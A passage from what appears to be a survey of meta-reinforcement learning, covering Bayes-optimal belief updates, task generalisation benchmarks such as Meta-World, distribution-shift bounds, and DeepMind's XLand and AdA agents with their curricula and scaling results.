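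Mikulik and colleagues also trained a small additional network to translate between a trained network's memory and the exact solution's counts, then checked whether the translated memory led to the same outputs. Translating the network's memory into counts worked well. Translating counts into the network's memory often worked less well, and they suspect that the networks stored more than the task required. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in two different internal states, and a translator cannot turn one set of counts into both.

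In the bandit problems, even untrained networks' memories matched those of the exact solution fairly closely, probably because a large random network already maps each history to a different internal state. The match in behaviour is therefore more persuasive evidence than the match in memory.

This result may not carry over to larger problems. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer recommended accepting *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) but doubted that problems with exact solutions resemble important ones. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the best policy and training finds it. Training did not find the best policy on the 50-armed bandit, where Duan and colleagues' agent performed worse than the Gittins index.

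Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, extended the comparison to a wider set of problems. They compared an RL² agent with one whose memory learns only by predicting upcoming observations and rewards, much like the encoder of VariBAD, and passes a compressed summary to the policy. The predictive agent's summaries were closer to the exact beliefs, even where both agents had reached the best policy. Only the predictive agent learned the best policy on hard problems that required seeking information, such as a version of the eleven-arm problem in which one arm reveals the best of the others. Training on reward alone does little to make a network remember a clue until its policy already uses the clue, whereas training on prediction teaches it to remember the clue from the start.

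### What a transformer stores in a new maze

A belief over tasks summarizes everything an agent needs from the past, but a network may store that information in another form. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) examined what a small transformer keeps in its context as it solves new mazes.

The experiments used five-by-five grids and tree-shaped mazes. In each new grid, the reward was in a different place and every square had a new code of ten numbers, so the transformer had to work out from recorded moves which squares were neighbours. A separate exploring program supplied these moves and any rewards it found. The transformer then received a starting square and had to give the best action. It was trained on examples of correct actions, so it learned to use the recorded experience but not to explore for itself.

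In new grids, the transformer came close to the highest possible return once its context contained one visit to the reward. Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values, did worse when trained on the same recorded moves. When the recorded moves contained only a roundabout route, the transformer took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

Fang and Rajan then tested which information the network used by training simple decoders to read quantities from its internal activity and by blocking its access to chosen parts of the context. In the grids, the network built a map. The entries for past moves came to hold the position of each square and the direction from there to the reward, and the network used that direction to choose its action.

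In the tree mazes, the network used a different method. The test maze had 127 positions. At the six positions leading from the root to the reward, the best move was to continue along that path. At the goal it was to stay put, and everywhere else it was to go back toward the root. The network marked the recorded moves that belonged to the path. To choose an action, it checked whether the current position appeared among the marked moves. If it did, the network followed the path, and otherwise it went back toward the root.

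Neither method matches a textbook algorithm. The network did not choose actions by stepping through the route from start to goal, since it still chose correctly with the intermediate squares blocked. It did not rely on a table of values either, because in the tree mazes the decoders could recover values only within two or three steps of the reward. Its context held partly finished calculations as well as a record of events. The theory specifies how an ideal agent should behave, but these results suggest that the calculation behind good behaviour can vary with the kind of task.

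### Changes within a lifetime

So far the task has stayed the same for a whole lifetime. If the designer lets the rules or the reward change partway through some training lifetimes, the hidden part of the state becomes a task $m_t$ that can itself change. Let $T(m' \mid m)$ be the probability that task $m$ turns into task $m'$ from one step to the next. The belief update then becomes

$$b_{t+1}(m') \propto p_{m'}(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \sum_m T(m' \mid m)\, b_t(m)$$

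The sum on the right accounts for a possible change of task, and multiplying by the factor in front then incorporates the new evidence. If tasks never change, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

In a variant of the example with safe and risky arms, the risky arm's reward switches between 1 and 0 with a probability of 10% before every pull. After the arm gives a 0, the chance that it will give a 1 on the next pull is 10%. If the agent leaves it alone, that chance rises to 18% one pull later, then to 24%, 30% and so on toward 50%, as the old observation becomes less informative. In a very long lifetime, the best policy stays with the risky arm while it gives 1, goes to the safe arm after a 0, and tries the risky arm again after five safe pulls. If the switching probability is 1%, it waits for 17 safe pulls. The agent should therefore forget faster if the arm switches more often in training.

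Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested whether networks learn to forget at the right rate. The networks predicted sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one changed abruptly and without warning. A predictor that ignores such changes can make large errors. Suppose 90 of the first 100 items are ones, the probabilities then reverse, and only one of the next ten items is a one. A simple counting rule applied to all 110 items puts the probability that the next item is a one at 82%, while the same rule restarted at the change puts it at 14%.

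Genewein and colleagues timed the changes in four ways. In one, changes came at fixed intervals, so a network could learn the timing exactly. In another, a sequence had an even chance of a change at its midpoint, each half had an even chance of one at its own midpoint, and so on. A recurrent network trained on this second pattern matched the performance of the exact Bayesian predictor for it on 10,000 sequences of 256 items. The network also did better than a predictor that is optimal for a different pattern of changes, because it had learned when changes were likely in this one.

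These networks only made predictions, so they never had to decide whether to give up reward to check for a change. Kuo and colleagues included problems that require such decisions. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent's reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, +10 for opening the treasure's door, and −1 for listening, which gives an unreliable clue about where the tiger is. In the changing version, the tiger can switch doors. Listening more gives the agent more evidence of where the tiger was, but the earlier clues may be out of date by the time it opens a door.

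### Changes that follow an unfamiliar pattern

Someone might train an agent on one rate of change and then use it where the rate is different. In the switching-arm example, we can calculate the reward lost to this mismatch. The table gives the average reward per pull over a very long lifetime for agents that follow the best policy for their training conditions. Always playing safe earns 0.60 per pull.

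| Switching probability in training | Safe pulls before a new try | Reward if the arm switches at 10% | Reward if the arm switches at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 17 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The losses are small because each agent still acts as if the arm will eventually switch and keeps checking. A network trained on fixed intervals could do much worse. If the bias changed every 20 items in training but changes every 30 items in use, the policy that was best in training discards good information at item 20 and reacts slowly to the change at item 30.

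An agent trained on arms that never switch faces a more basic problem. Suppose the risky arm has paid 1 several times and then pays 0. No training task could produce this sequence, so the last observation has probability 0 under every task the agent's belief still allows. The belief update then divides 0 by 0, so the new belief is undefined. A real network will still choose an action, but Ortega and colleagues point out that its response to combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training depends on how it happens to generalise. Its behaviour in lifetimes longer than those in training also depends on this, although networks trained on 20 steps still behaved well at 30 in tests by Mikulik and colleagues.

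A designer can prepare an agent for more kinds of change by varying the pattern of change during training. If some training arms switch at 1% and others at 10%, the switching rate becomes another hidden variable, which the agent can estimate from how often the arm has changed so far. The agent is still prepared only for the range of patterns it encountered in training. Experiments are needed to determine how it handles tasks outside the training distribution more generally.

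Even a perfectly trained agent has no built-in caution about unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as neutral toward ambiguity, meaning they act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain things were. They are also neutral toward risk, because they maximize only average return. A person who notices that the rules no longer make sense may slow down or avoid irreversible steps, but the outer score gives an agent no reason to do this unless caution raised its average return in training. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to both risk and ambiguity, and reports that these changes worked in basic decision-making experiments. Ortega and colleagues suggest another approach, adjusting how often each task appears in training according to how well the agent is doing on it.

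## What can differ between tasks, and how far agents generalise

A robot that has trained only with a moving target may still fail on ice, so a claim that an agent generalises to new tasks means little until we know how those tasks differ from the ones it trained on.

### What designers vary

| What varies | Example on the robot's floor | Part of the task that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the dynamics | A heavier robot, or 20% of moves slip | Transition function |
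| Goal | The mark lies on another square | Reward function |
| Rules | A door opens only after the robot has touched a switch | Form of the transition function, and often of the reward function |
| Appearance | The tiles have another colour | Observations |
| Other agents | A second robot gets in the way | Transition function, which includes the other robot's behaviour |
| Observation and action spaces | A camera replaces the bumpers, or the robot gains a gripper | The spaces themselves |

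Most research does not vary the observation space (the last row) between tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz treat a shared observation space as a convention, not a requirement of meta-learning, but it is also practical because an ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs. Designers can work around this limit by padding the observations. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, all of which use the same 39 numbers as observations. If a task has only one object, the numbers for the second object are zero.

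Yu and colleagues also distinguish *parametric* from *non-parametric* variation. Tasks that require the arm to reach for a puck vary parametrically, because they differ only in the puck's coordinates. The difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window is non-parametric, because no change of coordinates turns one into the other. Before 2019, most experiments in meta-reinforcement learning varied one or two numbers, such as the direction a simulated robot had to run. Changes of rules are usually non-parametric, and designers need a way to produce many of them. DeepMind did this with XLand, a simulated world with automatically generated games.

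### Four tests of generalisation

The easiest test uses new draws from the training distribution. In Meta-World's ML1 test, the agent trains on one type of task, such as pushing a puck, with 50 random arrangements of object and goal, then attempts arrangements it has not seen. The 2021 revision of the Meta-World paper specifies 50 held-out arrangements, while the current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, specifies 10.

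A test of interpolation uses unseen values that lie between those used in training. For example, the robot might train on floors where 5% or 20% of moves slip, then drive on one where 10% do.

A test of extrapolation uses values beyond the trained range. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) trained agents to reach goals close to their starting point, then tested them on goals up to four times as far away in each direction.

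The hardest test uses new kinds of task. In Meta-World's ML10 test, the agent trains on ten types of task and then has to learn five others, including closing a door and pulling a lever. Language models face a similar test when they train on some games and then play unseen ones.

Only the tests on new draws use tasks from the training distribution. The others use out-of-distribution tasks, although a new kind of task can be hard to distinguish from a familiar task with a new parameter value. Yu and colleagues point out that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look nearly the same for some object positions. They hope enough variety will make such overlaps common.

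### A guarantee for small shifts

If the test distribution is close to the training distribution, a short argument limits how much an agent can lose. Suppose each of the $H$ episodes in a lifetime earns between 0 and 1, so the return of a lifetime lies between 0 and $H$. Let $V(m)$ be the expected lifetime return of a fixed policy in task $m$. The *total variation distance* between the training distribution $p$ and the test distribution $q$ is

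$$D_{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m |p(m) - q(m)|$$

This is the share of probability that one would have to move from some tasks to others to turn $p$ into $q$. In the worst case, all of it moves from tasks where the policy earns $H$ to tasks where it earns nothing. Therefore

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q}[V(m)] - \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}[V(m)]\right| \le H \cdot D_{TV}(p, q)$$

Suppose the mark lies in the left half of the floor in 50% of training lifetimes and 60% of lifetimes in use, with all squares within each half equally likely. The distance between the two distributions is 0.1. With $H = 100$, the average return can change by at most 10 points, so a robot that averages 80 under the training distribution will average at least 70 in use.

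The bound gives no information about tasks outside the support of $p$, meaning tasks that have no probability of appearing in training. If all the test tasks are of this kind, the distance is 1 and the bound allows a change of 100 points, which is the whole range of possible returns. The distance also ignores how similar two tasks are. If every training floor has a slip rate of 5%, a floor with a rate of 5.1% and a sheet of ice are both at distance 1.

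The same problem affects newly drawn tasks when the agent trains on a fixed sample of tasks. If an agent trains on 50 arrangements of a puck and a goal, its training distribution is effectively those 50 tasks, and almost any new arrangement lies outside it. An agent that succeeds on a new arrangement has learned something that the tasks share, but we can't use the bound to predict whether an agent will succeed.

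### Goals and conditions beyond the trained range

The experiments by Mehta and colleagues are dated, but they show how strongly the training range can affect the result. They used a standard test for MAML, the method that learns good starting weights. In this test, a point on a plane starts at the origin and has to move to an unknown goal, whose coordinates normally lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Mehta and colleagues changed only this range, then tested each agent after one gradient step on goals with coordinates between −2 and 2.

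| Range of each goal coordinate in training | Runs that converged, out of five |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 |

Agents trained on the standard range coped reasonably well with goals outside it. Agents trained on the other ranges did much worse on average, even when the training range covered every test goal. The widest range did not produce a more general agent, mainly because training on it usually failed. Some of this may be due to the settings, which came from earlier work on the standard range. In a similar navigation test with a simulated legged robot, Mehta and colleagues found stable performance for every training range they tried.

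Mehta and colleagues use the term *meta-overfitting* for when the starting weights come to suit some tasks at the expense of others. In a test where a simulated humanoid had to run in a given direction, policies that already did well kept doing well after the inner loop's gradient step. Policies that did badly, and so most needed to adapt, often stayed bad or got worse. They also tried a curriculum that favoured tasks in which adaptation visibly changed the agent's behaviour. This made training on the plane more stable, but gradient steps still made some policies worse.

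The difficulty of the test tasks can also distort such comparisons. When a simulated ant had to run at a target speed between 0 and 3, it scored best near 0, where it only had to stand still. It did better at some untrained speeds close to 0 than at the higher speeds within its training range, which an average over many speeds would hide.

A simple model shows why an agent can fail completely outside its training range. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that ends each episode in a randomly chosen state until it finds the goal, then returns to the goal in every later episode. If an exploratory episode ends at goal $g$ with probability $d(g)$, the agent needs $1/d(g)$ episodes on average to find it. The best exploration therefore minimises $\sum_g p(g)/d(g)$, where $p(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ in training.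 This makes $d(g)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(g)}$, so the agent never finds a goal that had zero probability in training.

Suppose the mark always lies on one of the same ten squares during training. The best policy tries only those squares and finds the mark in 10 episodes on average. If the mark lies on any of the other 90 squares after training, the robot never finds it, however long the lifetime. Now suppose that in 1% of training lifetimes the mark lies on one of those 90 squares, chosen at random. The best policy can then find the mark on any square, taking about 13 episodes if it is on one of the usual ten and about 390 if it is elsewhere.

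Ajay and colleagues built DiAMetR, a method that tries to supply such unusual tasks automatically. It learns a model of how the training tasks differ, then uses the model to generate tasks further from them, such as goals outside the trained circle. It trains several policies, each on the hardest mix of tasks within a set distance of the training distribution. At test time, it treats choosing among these policies as a bandit problem and finds the best one by trial and error over 250 lifetimes.

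In four simulated control problems, with shifts in goal position or wind speed, DiAMetR matched or outperformed RL², VariBAD and another method, HyperX. Its returns fell as the shift grew, but more slowly than theirs. The comparison was fair in that the other agents could train further on 250 lifetimes from the test distribution, but this is a lot of experience for an agent that is supposed to adapt quickly. A policy trained for the largest shifts did worse when the shift was small. Since the model generates new tasks by varying what it has learned from the training tasks, the experiments give no reason to expect it to generate a different kind of task.

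More recently, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested changes in dynamics in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. They had a simulated humanoid reproduce recorded movements and measured the error in its joint positions. In unfamiliar wind and gravity, an agent trained without such variation had an error of 195, compared with 152 for one trained with it. In familiar conditions, however, the varied training raised the error from 117 to 133. Grigsby and colleagues attribute this increase to the agent averaging its actions over all conditions because it cannot tell which it is in. Adding a component that infers the conditions from recent experience reduced the errors to 146 in unfamiliar conditions and 122 in familiar ones.

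### New kinds of task in Meta-World

Meta-World tests whether agents can generalise across larger differences between tasks. Its 50 types of task all use the same simulated arm and combine reaching, pushing and grasping, so what an agent learns on one type could help it with another. The positions of objects and goals vary within each type. In the ML10 benchmark, agents train on ten types, and in ML45 they train on 45. Each benchmark holds out five more types for testing. The agent isn't told which type it faces or where the goal is. An attempt usually counts as a success if the object ends up within a few centimetres of its goal.

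The 2021 revision of the paper by Yu and colleagues reports the following success rates, which are now a historical baseline.

| Method | ML10, training types | ML10, new types | ML45, training types | ML45, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 25% | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| RL² | 50% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| PEARL | 43% | 0% | 11% | 30% |

In ML10, RL², the agent with a recurrent memory, did best on the task types it had trained on but transferred little to new ones. MAML did better on the new types than on its training types, probably more because of the choice of test tasks than because of MAML itself. There were only five new types, so solving one more raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Even on the training types, no method succeeded in more than half of its attempts, so poor generalisation was only part of the problem.

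Later results are hard to compare with these. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmark's reward functions had changed without documentation, and that researchers had compared results across the two versions. In one task, the reward for success was around 1,200 in the old version and 10 in the new one. When McLean and colleagues reran the tests with ten runs per method, MAML did about equally well with both versions, but RL² did much worse with the old one. They suspect this is because RL² receives the raw reward as an input. Changing the scale of the reward can affect such an agent even if the best behaviour stays the same.

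McLean and colleagues describe the overall performance of both methods as modest, and other recent results are similar. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, reports MAML success rates of 21.0% on training types and 13.2% on new ones. Newer methods do not consistently beat MAML. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven methods on the new types in ML10, and MAML has the best average rank, ahead of the paper's own method and three based on transformers. The order varies by task, however, with RL² ranking first at opening a drawer and joint last at sweeping an object into a hole.

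Two results from 2026 exceed 50%, but in both cases the agent gets more help. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) uses a memory that is itself a small model and trains on the agent's experience during each episode. It reports a success rate of over 50% on new types of task in ML10 and ML45. The agent sees the coordinates of the goal, which the standard version of these tests hides, so it has to work out the type of task but not where the goal is. The older methods were run under the same protocol, so METTA's lead over them is informative, but its success rate is not comparable with those in the table.

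*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that learns by imitation instead of from rewards, and whose weights are fine-tuned on a few examples of each new task. Even with this help, it succeeds much less often on new types of task (56.8% in ML10 and 37.5% in ML45) than on the types it trained on (87% and 79%).

### How many tasks it takes to stop memorising

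An agent can score well in training by memorising the solution to each task and recognising which task it faces. This might be enough on the robot's floor. If the training program places the mark at random, the expected share of squares it has not yet used after $n$ tasks is $0.99^n$, which is 37% after 100 tasks and 5% after 300. By then, an agent that remembers every earlier position of the mark will find it almost every time, without having learned to search anywhere else.

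Memorising stops working when the possible tasks far outnumber the training tasks. Grigsby and colleagues studied this with ColorGrid, a square grid in which each cell has its own reward and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. The layout of the cells can change completely between tasks, and the rewards also vary. The 81 cells of a nine-by-nine grid can be arranged in about $6 \times 10^{120}$ ways.

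Grigsby and colleagues varied the number of training layouts and the number of training reward functions separately, and gave a version of RL² six episodes to adapt to each test task. Adding either layouts or reward functions improved performance on new tasks, but the gap in performance between training tasks and new tasks closed only when the agent had trained on a diverse mixture of both. Training on a thousand reward functions in a single layout would give an agent no reason to learn how to explore an unfamiliar one. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, which the researchers concede puts RL² at a slight disadvantage, so the number of tasks required could differ if the agent collected its own experience.

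The number of tasks needed to prevent memorising therefore depends on how many things vary independently and on whether the training tasks cover each of them. Meta-World randomises the positions of objects because if a door always stood in one place and a drawer in another, an agent could identify the task from the location alone.

Adding more types of task has had less effect so far. McLean and colleagues found that MAML performed about equally well on training sets of 10, 25 and 45 types. This is only weak evidence that variety does not help, because ML10 and ML45 hold out different types for testing, and 45 types is still a small sample of what a robot arm can do. The length of training also matters. In Atamuradov's experiment, progress on the training types at first carried over to new ones, but the agent later specialised in the training types.

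The obvious next step is to generate far more tasks. Grigsby and colleagues expect environments to become easy to produce, thanks to faster simulators and language models that write code. They are less optimistic about reward functions, which are hard to design in large numbers and can reward the wrong behaviour once an agent optimises them.

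## What happens when the range of tasks is made very wide

Programs can generate enormous numbers of tasks, so researchers have been able to test what agents gain from a much wider task distribution. The *width* of a distribution depends on the number, diversity and difficulty of its tasks. A designer can increase one of these without changing the others much.

Suppose a program paints each of the 100 tiles on the robot's floor black or white at random. This turns one task into $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, but the robot only has to learn to ignore the colours. Adding ice to some floors and a locked door to others creates far fewer tasks, but they are more diverse because they require different skills. Hiding the key behind a second locked door makes a task harder without adding a new kind of problem.

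A huge number of possible tasks is weak evidence that the range of tasks is wide. The nine-by-nine grids used by Grigsby and colleagues have far more possible layouts than the $10^{40}$ tasks that DeepMind estimates for XLand, its best-known task generator. But in every layout the agent has the same problem, finding the best cell, while XLand's tasks can require an agent to explore, combine objects or cooperate.

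### Worlds and games in XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) introduced XLand and trained agents on 700,000 of its games. An XLand task combines a *world*, a *game* and the policies of any other players. The world is a three-dimensional landscape with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Players see it in the first person and can carry objects. The controls and physics are the same in every task, but the landscape, objects, goals and other players vary.

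The game gives each player a goal, which is a condition that is either true or false. The generator builds goals from simple relations, such as being near something, seeing it or holding it. A goal might be "hold the yellow pyramid, or stand near the black cube while seeing the opponent". If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when relation $j$ of option $i$ holds in state $s$ and 0 when it doesn't, the task reward for goal $g$ is

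$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

A goal is satisfied when every relation in at least one of its options holds. The player earns 1 for each step in which its goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's goal is not to be seen.

The agent received its goal as an input but not its reward, so it had to recognise from what it saw whether the goal was satisfied. The tests measured how well it did in a single episode, not whether it improved over several. Stooke and colleagues report that it earned some reward in every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had kept out of training. This standard is easy to meet, since an episode lasts 900 steps and the agent earns some reward if it satisfies the goal in just one of them.

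Stooke and colleagues trained this agent with reinforcement learning, but they had to keep changing the distribution of training tasks as the agents improved. Each generation of agents also learned partly by imitating the one before.

### Rules the agent has to discover

DeepMind's next agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), had to learn within a lifetime. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added *production rules* to XLand. A production rule has a condition and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Different tasks have different rules, so the transition function varies much more than in the original XLand.

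To build a task, the generator picks a goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that lead to the objects the goal requires. It also adds objects the solution doesn't need and dead-end rules that can destroy something the agent does need. An agent that triggers every rule it finds will often make the task unsolvable for the rest of the episode. The generator can also hide a whole rule, an object in it, or the relation that triggers it, so that the agent has to find out by experiment what the rule does.

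The estimated $10^{40}$ tasks are combinations of a few ingredients. Four shapes and three colours make 12 kinds of object. Seven relations, each between two objects, give $7 \times 12 \times 12 = 1{,}008$ conditions, and there are 455 ways to choose up to three new objects. That makes about 460,000 possible rules, and over $10^{26}$ ways to combine five of them. The rest of the estimate comes from the goal, the starting objects and the choice of what to hide. Every rule still has the same form, in which a relation between objects causes some objects to replace others.

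AdA trained on a much smaller sample. Its main task pool combined 500,000 games with 50,000 worlds, for a total of 25 billion tasks. The single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, and each episode lasted at least 75 steps, so it trained on at most about 5% of the pool.

AdA receives the goal as six numbers, which encode the relation, whether it is negated, and the shape and colour of both objects. It earns reward only while the goal condition holds. Unlike the 2021 agent, it also observes its last reward. Since the goal is given from the start, AdA mainly has to learn during its lifetime how the world works.

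### One task from start to finish

In a hand-written test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA's goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One of two hidden rules creates the cube when the agent brings the right objects together, and the other destroys objects that the agent needs. The landscape makes exploration harder because it limits the view and has drops that the agent cannot climb back up.

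In its first episodes, AdA tries different combinations of objects until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. A dead end ruins only the current episode, because the next reset restores the objects but doesn't erase AdA's memory. Once it has found the right pair, it collects those objects more directly and spends more of each later episode holding the cube. By the eighth episode, its score is close to that of a copy of AdA that the team had trained further on the test tasks.

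We can calculate how fast an ideal agent would improve on a simpler test task. Only one of three spheres creates the goal object when picked up, and the agent has time to reach just one sphere per episode. In the first episode, the agent guesses and succeeds with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$. In the second, it repeats a successful choice or tries one of the other two spheres, so it succeeds with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$. In the third, it always succeeds.

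### How AdA learns

AdA keeps the basic scheme of RL². Its memory is a six-layer Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores results from earlier steps for later use. Each layer stores results from 300 steps. Because each layer builds on results that already carry information about the past, AdA can in principle use information from up to $6 \times 300 = 1{,}800$ steps back. This is long enough to cover six episodes of the maximum length, the most that AdA had in a training lifetime. The Adaptive Agents Team found that a plain recurrent network did not learn to adapt in these tasks, but that letting it look up stored results recovered most of the transformer's advantage.

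The outer loop uses an algorithm called Muesli. It trains the network to predict rewards, values and action probabilities up to four steps ahead. To improve the policy, it estimates each action's *advantage* $\hat{A}(a)$, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average, and moves the policy toward

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\,\exp\!\big(\text{clip}(\hat{A}(a))\big)$$

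The clip function limits extreme values so that one surprising result cannot change the policy too much. Suppose two actions each have a probability of 50% and their scaled advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. If clipping does not change these values, the target probabilities are 88% and 12%.

Large networks also needed *distillation*, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's action probabilities. The team first trained a teacher with a 23-million-parameter transformer. AdA then learned from both the teacher and reward for its first 4 billion training steps. Without a teacher, a transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million, but with a teacher it did clearly better. Training the single-player agent took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, including a week for the teacher, and the agent was still improving when training stopped.

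### Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability

Most randomly drawn XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. An *automatic curriculum* selects training tasks based on the agent's current performance. The Adaptive Agents Team compared two such curricula.

*No-op filtering* runs the current agent on a new task for ten episodes and compares its scores with those of a policy that does nothing. The task enters training only if the agent's scores vary and differ enough from the idle policy's. The filter also rejects the task as too easy if the agent satisfies the goal at least 40% of the time in more than five of the ten episodes.

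*Prioritised level replay*, or PLR, keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks that seem most useful and trains the agent only on those. It measures usefulness by the agent's prediction error,

$$\left|r_t + \gamma\, \hat{v}_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t\right|$$

where $\hat{v}_t$ is the return the agent expects from step $t$ on. A large error suggests that the agent still has something to learn. The filter uses only errors from the last episode of a lifetime, since errors in earlier episodes are a normal part of exploring. When a new task has a higher score than the lowest-scoring one in the archive, it takes that task's place.

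Both filters led to much higher scores than drawing tasks at random, and PLR did best, especially in long lifetimes. As training went on, both selected tasks with more rules, although neither was designed to. *POET* goes further and creates new environments as its agents improve. A smaller experiment in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) also found that intermediate tasks matter. Agents trained on a series of increasingly complex environments mastered the hardest one, but an agent trained only on the two hardest did not.

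A curriculum changes the task distribution $p(m)$ during training, so the outer score is no longer an average over a fixed distribution. The agent learns its prior from the tasks the curriculum selects, and people still choose the selection rule.

### AdA's results on new tasks

The Adaptive Agents Team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks with new games and landscapes. AdA did better with more episodes on over 80% of them, with the largest gain between the first and second episodes. In a single episode, it did as well as an agent trained only for single episodes, so learning to adapt did not make its first attempts worse. A separate agent, trained partly on cooperative tasks, improved on almost 90% of two-player test tasks.

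These tests used new tasks drawn from the generator. To see how AdA handled situations that people find natural, the team wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and recruited 100 human players, who first practised on 23 other tasks. People can't erase their memories between attempts, so each player got only one attempt at each test task, lasting one, two, three, five or eight episodes. Median scores rose with the number of episodes for both AdA and the human players, and on most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply as the players'.

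The result supports the claim that AdA can adapt to tasks of this kind within minutes, as people do. We can conclude little from it about how much experience AdA and people each need overall. AdA takes 7.5 steps per second of game time, so its 100 billion training steps amount to about 420 years of play. Some human players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The team had used results on the hand-written tasks to choose AdA's training settings, so the tasks had influenced the agent's design even though they were new to it.

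AdA failed some tasks that people could solve. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player must push them with a third object. Situations that call for a tool like this are extremely rare in XLand, so an agent may get almost no practice in this basic skill even with $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Showing AdA a person's successful solution in the first episode helped in some tasks, but AdA still could not solve this one. The team suggests that Spacer Tool may be too far from the training distribution.

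AdA also did not seem to adjust its exploration to the length of its lifetime. It is given the number of episodes remaining, and the Bayes-adaptive policy can sometimes explore more when many remain. But AdA's score in the first episode was the same whether it had one episode or eight. The best policy for these tasks may not need to give up reward early on, or training may have discouraged doing so because it counted every episode's reward and discounted later ones.

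### What more scale changed

The team then varied the network, its memory and the tasks. They paid particular attention to the 20th percentile of scores, which an agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of the test tasks, because an average can hide failures on the hardest ones.

| What changed | Range | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, especially at the 20th percentile and with more episodes |
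| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, even when a shorter memory could already cover the whole lifetime |
| Size of the task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Higher scores with the larger pool, and a bigger gain for the larger network |
| Variety of worlds | One empty room or 4,000 landscapes | In the empty room, scores fell once the transformer exceeded 42 million parameters; with many landscapes, they rose up to at least 75 million |

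The comparison in the last row separates the effect of the number of tasks from that of their diversity and difficulty. The empty room had 5,000 arrangements of objects and 50,000 games, which made 250 million tasks, compared with 200 million in the varied landscapes. But its tasks needed no real navigation, and making the networks larger stopped helping beyond a certain size. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two sets of agents learned from different teachers and were evaluated on different tests.

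The advantage of large networks also depends on which computation one counts. With the same total computation, scores peaked at about 57 million transformer parameters. The team suspects that its hardware ran larger networks inefficiently when they were choosing actions. When the team counted only the computation used for learning, larger networks still did better.

Short training lifetimes also limited adaptation. Agents that trained on up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13. Agents with a longer memory that trained on up to 24 episodes kept improving in lifetimes of over half an hour.

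### Cheaper worlds and unfamiliar goals

DeepMind did not release XLand, and few researchers could train on 64 chips for five weeks. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt XLand's system of goals and rules on a flat grid that can run millions of steps per second. It provides sets of one to three million tasks at four levels of diversity, with up to 18 rules in a task. In the simplest set, the agent does not have to trigger any rules before reaching the goal, but the set still includes many goals and objects.

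The agent in these experiments, a version of RL², saw neither the goal nor the rules, so it had to learn from reward what it was supposed to achieve. It had 25 episodes in each test task. On the most diverse set of tasks, it was still far from optimal after a trillion training steps. At the speed of AdA's teacher, which completed 25 billion steps in about a week, a trillion steps would take around 40 weeks.

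Nikulin and colleagues also tested whether the agent could handle new types of goal. They trained it on a million tasks that included every type of rule but left out some types of goal, then tested it on tasks with the missing goals. It did much worse on these than on its training tasks, even in the simplest task set. The result doesn't show that a better agent would also fail, because this one used a plain recurrent memory, the design that had failed to adapt in XLand.

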